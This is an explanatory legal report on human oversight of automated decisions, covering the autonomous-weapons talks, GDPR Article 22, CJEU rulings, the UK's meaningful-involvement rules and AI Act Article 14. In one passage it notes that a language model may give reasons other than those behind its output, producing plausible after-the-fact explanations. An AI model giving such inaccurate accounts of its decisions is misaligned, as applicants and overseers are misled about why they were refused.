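The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. By September, 76 states had backed negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. Campaigners wanted a mandate to negotiate a new protocol within one year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting treaty negotiations.

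The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, while about 100 countries wanted them, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure, and delegates argued over a few words until after four in the morning on 21 November. The conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegates rejected "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

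Government experts have a two-year mandate to develop an international instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. A binding protocol remains possible, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October.

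The change from "negotiate" to "develop" still allows a treaty, but the states that opposed binding rules can block one in 2028. Some observers and former military officials therefore suggest that other states prepare to work outside the convention, where they would not need everyone's consent. Governments banned anti-personnel mines this way in 1997, though neither the United States nor Russia has joined that treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could require its members to maintain human control and put pressure on other armies, but it would not bind countries that refused to sign.

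## What the law requires in automated civil decisions

Data protection law is more specific than weapons law about what a person must contribute to a decision, because some rights depend on whether a person was really involved. Suppose a woman applies for help with her rent. The benefits office's software compares her application and bank statements with past claims, calculates an 82% probability that she is ineligible, and recommends refusal. A clerk who has the power to overrule the software opens the file, looks at it for half a minute and clicks "refuse". The probability was high mainly because of two large deposits in her account, which were a loan from her sister to pay for a funeral.

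### Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree, as refusing someone rent support clearly does. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene, give their own point of view and contest the decision.

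This is much less than a general right to a human decision, a right Huq also rejected. A government could pass a law allowing software to refuse rent support by itself, as long as the law included suitable safeguards.

Article 22 applies only to decisions that are solely automated, meaning that no person was meaningfully involved. An office can therefore avoid the article by adding a reviewer to every decision, and the person affected may end up with fewer rights than if nobody had looked at their file. This gives organisations a reason to employ reviewers who do very little.

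Regulators have tried to remove that incentive through guidance. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, summarised British and EU guidance as saying that reviewers should not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation. They must weigh it up, and they need the "authority and competence" to go against it. A trainee who understands the software but needs a manager's permission to overrule it would not meet this standard, nor would a manager who may overrule anything but doesn't know what the software measures.

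The easiest cases are those in which no person reviews the decision. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers when it suspected fraud or when their customer ratings were too low, and it permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. After complaints from 171 French drivers, the Dutch regulator fined the company almost €825 million, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

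### SCHUFA and the score that decides

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and passes the scores to lenders. A lender turned down a woman, identified in court as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but refused to disclose which factors it used or how much each one counted, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that the lenders decided whether to lend.

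The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) had to decide whether the score could itself be a decision under Article 22. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), it reasoned as follows:

1. The word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability about someone.
2. SCHUFA calculated the probability automatically.
3. A low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so the score significantly affected the applicant.

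The score therefore counted as a solely automated decision, which Article 22 forbids unless an exception applies. The Court also held that this prohibition applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency wouldn't have to explain its score because it had made no decision, and the bank couldn't because banks generally don't know how the agency calculated the score.

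The Court's test is what determined the result, regardless of who signed the letter. This resembles Davidovic's test of whether human judgment explains a strike. It is hard to measure how heavily someone relies on a score. If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, its staff may be simply following the score, or they may be reading each file carefully and agreeing with a score that is usually right. The Court accepted the German court's findings about lenders and did not set a percentage that would count as heavy reliance.

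It is also unclear how far the judgment covers an office that runs its own software. The Court described the gap as a risk where three parties are involved, but the benefits office has access to its own system and could explain the result. The woman's lawyer could still argue that the software's score played a "determining role" in the refusal, the phrase the Court used about credit scores. The office would answer that the software only prepared a decision for the clerk.

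### Dun and Bradstreet Austria and the right to an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court took up the problem raised by SCHUFA's appeal to trade secrecy. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The GDPR entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the two sides disagreed about how much the agency had to tell her.

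The Court held that the agency must explain, concisely and in terms she could understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step in the calculation. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. The benefits office might, for example, tell the woman that its software would have recommended approval without the two deposits. She would then know to send proof of the loan.

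The requirement to explain what the system "actually applied" could be difficult to meet with a language model, because the reasons the model gives may not be the ones behind its answer. An office would not meet the requirement by asking a model to write a plausible explanation after the refusal.

An agency that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the agency's interests against the applicant's. National law can't give secrecy priority in every case. A judge may therefore see how much each factor counted even if the applicant never does.

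But this right to an explanation mainly helps people subject to solely automated decisions. If the clerk's half minute counts as meaningful involvement, the benefits office can argue that it doesn't owe the woman this explanation.

### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

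The Act also loosens the rules so that organisations may make most solely automated decisions if they tell people about them, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention when asked. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The ICO describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

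The Act doesn't define "meaningful", although ministers may decide, with Parliament's approval, that particular kinds of case do or don't have meaningful involvement. The regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), fills part of the gap. It says that the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
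- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take account of the relevant data and factors.

Someone should do this for every person the organisation makes a decision about. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the people whose files nobody checks get no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count either, because designers finish their work long before anyone applies and can't change a particular result.

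The guidance is stricter on this point than the compromise wording at the Geneva weapons talks, which might let a commander make every decision before launch. An army might satisfy that wording by considering only a valley and a type of target, but a British landlord who wants to say that a person chose the tenants must have someone consider each tenant. The landlord can instead leave the choice to software, but must then provide the safeguards.

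The guidance treats simple rules differently. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept and a machine rejects the others, the ICO says that a person made the decision and the machine merely applied it. A benefits office could say the same about a fixed limit on savings. This makes sense where someone has written the whole judgment down in advance. But a strict savings limit, set by someone who knew nothing about the woman, could also exclude her because of her sister's loan. She might then lack the protection she would have had if software had evaluated her.

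The ICO has also looked at how employers use recruitment software, and most told it that the software only supported their managers' decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Decisions about the successful candidates in the same recruitment round may have had meaningful human involvement, so the legal status of a decision can differ between applicants.

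The rules are less strict for police and intelligence services. Police may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as public security or to avoid obstructing an investigation, but someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. A decision therefore falls outside the rule if an officer has that opportunity, even if the officer never uses it.

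### Article 14 of the AI Act

Under the data protection rules, the test is whether a particular decision had enough human involvement. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates how companies build certain systems and organisations use them. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used for welfare benefits, credit, recruitment, policing and courts. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

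Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The supplier has to deliver it in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

1. understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
2. remain aware of automation bias
3. interpret the output correctly
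4. decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. intervene, or stop the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

An extra rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Two people who both trust the machine could easily confirm the same mistake, so the rule's value depends on the checks being separate.

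These duties attach to the system, so they can apply even where a person formally makes the final decision, as the National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* points out. An employer might hope to avoid Article 22 by putting a manager at the end of the process, but it can't avoid Article 14 that way.

However, most of the list concerns what overseers are able to do. Even if a supplier provides clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and an override button, overseers could still approve everything. The warning looks particularly weak, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a biased system as readily as a fair one even after being warned. Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could be the most useful of these requirements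 if it means enough time and staff, but the article doesn't specify either.

Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to approve each decision. An overseer might watch a benefits system's overall error rate and stop it when something goes wrong, without opening the woman's file.

### What the omnibus has changed

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The part on AI has become law, but the part on data protection has not.

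The AI amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as benefits, credit and recruitment, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. A benefits office that uses such a system in December 2026 therefore doesn't have to comply with Article 14 yet.

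The Commission also wanted to rewrite Article 22 to state when organisations may make solely automated decisions. The new wording would have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft of the member states' first compromise text dropped the change.

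The Council, which represents those states, agreed its position on the data protection package on 21 October 2026. It still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, which had not adopted its own position by then, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form as of early December.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
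|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force; changes to the GDPR still under negotiation |
| UK rules on meaningful human involvement | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14, for benefits, credit and recruitment | Applies from 2 December 2027 |

Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the UK rules don't apply to decisions made before February. The ICO must write a code of practice that courts will have to take into account, but the code probably won't take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

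### Green's case against relying on reviewers

All these rules assume that a suitable reviewer can make an automated decision acceptable. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies from around the world and found three main approaches: restricting solely automated decisions, requiring that a person can override the system, and requiring that the person's involvement be meaningful.

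Green's first objection is that these policies expect people to judge an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes, which they mostly can't do reliably. The experiments on reviewers broadly support this, although some reviewers do better under the right conditions.

The other objection is that oversight can legitimise a bad system. An agency can answer criticism of its software by saying that an official always makes the final decision, and the supplier can say the same. If something goes wrong, that official gets the blame, even though managers chose the software and set the workload.

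The Dutch tax authority used software to pick out childcare benefit claims that might be fraudulent. Officials reviewed the claims with the highest risk scores, but nobody told them why the software had scored a family highly, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Despite this human review, the process helped to ruin thousands of families.

Green proposes that agencies justify a system before using it. The benefits office would have to show that predicting eligibility from bank statements is appropriate at all. If it planned to rely on clerks to catch the software's mistakes, it would also need evidence that they do so under realistic conditions. The public, or a body accountable to it, would review this justification and could reject the software.

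That would prevent some harm that no reviewer could, since a clerk can overturn one refusal but can't decide that the office should stop using the software. It would also be slow, and an agency might learn to produce convincing paperwork. Even a well-justified system would make mistakes about individuals, which gives defenders of human reviewers a good reply.

Green's evidence is strongest about reviewers who check a machine's recommendations for errors, but reviewers can have other purposes. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist, argues in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022) that human discretion can serve individual justice, the idea that officials should assess each case on its own merits instead of generalising from earlier ones. In an appeal, the claimant can supply a fact that the software never had, such as the reason for the two deposits. The reviewer can explain the refusal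 in conversation and find out that the claimant misunderstood a question. If the rules allow it, the reviewer can also show mercy, perhaps by accepting an application that is late because of the funeral.

These purposes justify a reviewer who hears from the claimant and has time to listen, but not a clerk who approves recommendations all day. The UK guidance similarly distinguishes human involvement before a decision from human intervention afterwards. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the later reviewer should see all the original data and consider any new evidence, and the organisation must normally respond within a month.

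Relying on appeals also has a weakness, because many people who are wrongly refused will not appeal. Someone who has just lost a relative and is behind on the rent may be less likely than most to appeal. Appeals can still support the kind of scrutiny Green wants. The ICO recommends that organisations monitor the results, because if reviewers regularly change the software's decisions, the software may be faulty. A low rate of changes is harder to interpret, since the software may be accurate or the reviewers may be deferring to it.

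### The clerk's half minute

The clerk in the rent case had the authority to overrule the software. Whether the refusal was a human decision depends on the test:

| Test | Likely result |
|---|---|
| GDPR guidance | Solely automated, if the clerk routinely applies recommendations |
| *OQ v Land Hessen* | The score may itself be the decision, if low scores nearly always lead to refusal |
| UK guidance | Solely automated, like the manager's glance at the red candidates |
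| UK test for intelligence services | Not entirely automated, because the clerk could have said no |
| Article 14, from December 2027 | The supplier may comply even though the clerk never questions the software |

In the EU, the office would therefore probably need an exception to Article 22, most likely a law authorising such decisions. In the UK, it could keep using the software, but it would have to tell the woman about the automated decision and let her challenge it. If her bank statements revealed a health condition and the decision relied on that, the stricter rules on sensitive data would apply.

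None of these tests sets a minimum time. Half a minute could be enough if the office helped only local residents and an applicant had entered an address in another city. In the woman's case, the clerk needed to find out where two deposits had come from, which probably meant writing to her.

A clerk who spends half a minute on each file gets through 120 an hour. At five minutes per file, that would fall to 12, and few benefits offices could afford ten times as many clerks. But if the software recommended refusing one claim in ten, the office could approve the other nine automatically, and the clerk could spend five minutes on each proposed refusal in the same total time. The approvals would then be solely automated decisions and would need their own legal basis and safeguards. The office would also pay some people who weren't entitled to the money, and might later demand it back. Still, the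 clerk's time would go to the people most likely to suffer from a mistake.

### Competence without empathy

The guidance on Article 22, the UK guidance and the AI Act all require competence and authority, but none requires empathy or compassion. A clerk who felt nothing about the funeral could meet every requirement by asking about the deposits, recognising that a loan is not income, and changing the result.

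Empathy might still help the clerk do this. A clerk who imagined being in the woman's position might wonder about the deposits when another would not, or recognize an angry and confused letter as a request for a review. The rules allow empathy, and mercy where an official has discretion, but they don't require an office to choose or train its reviewers for empathy.

The rules require a human being. If the benefits office replaced the clerk with a second AI system, the decision would still be solely automated, even if that system investigated every deposit and overturned more wrong refusals than the clerk had. The other qualities the rules list are understanding the system, weighing the relevant facts and having the power to change the result. Engineers might build the first two into a machine, and the office could give it the third. So anyone who defends requiring a person needs a reason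 other than these abilities, such as the claimant's interest in having somebody who can answer for the refusal.
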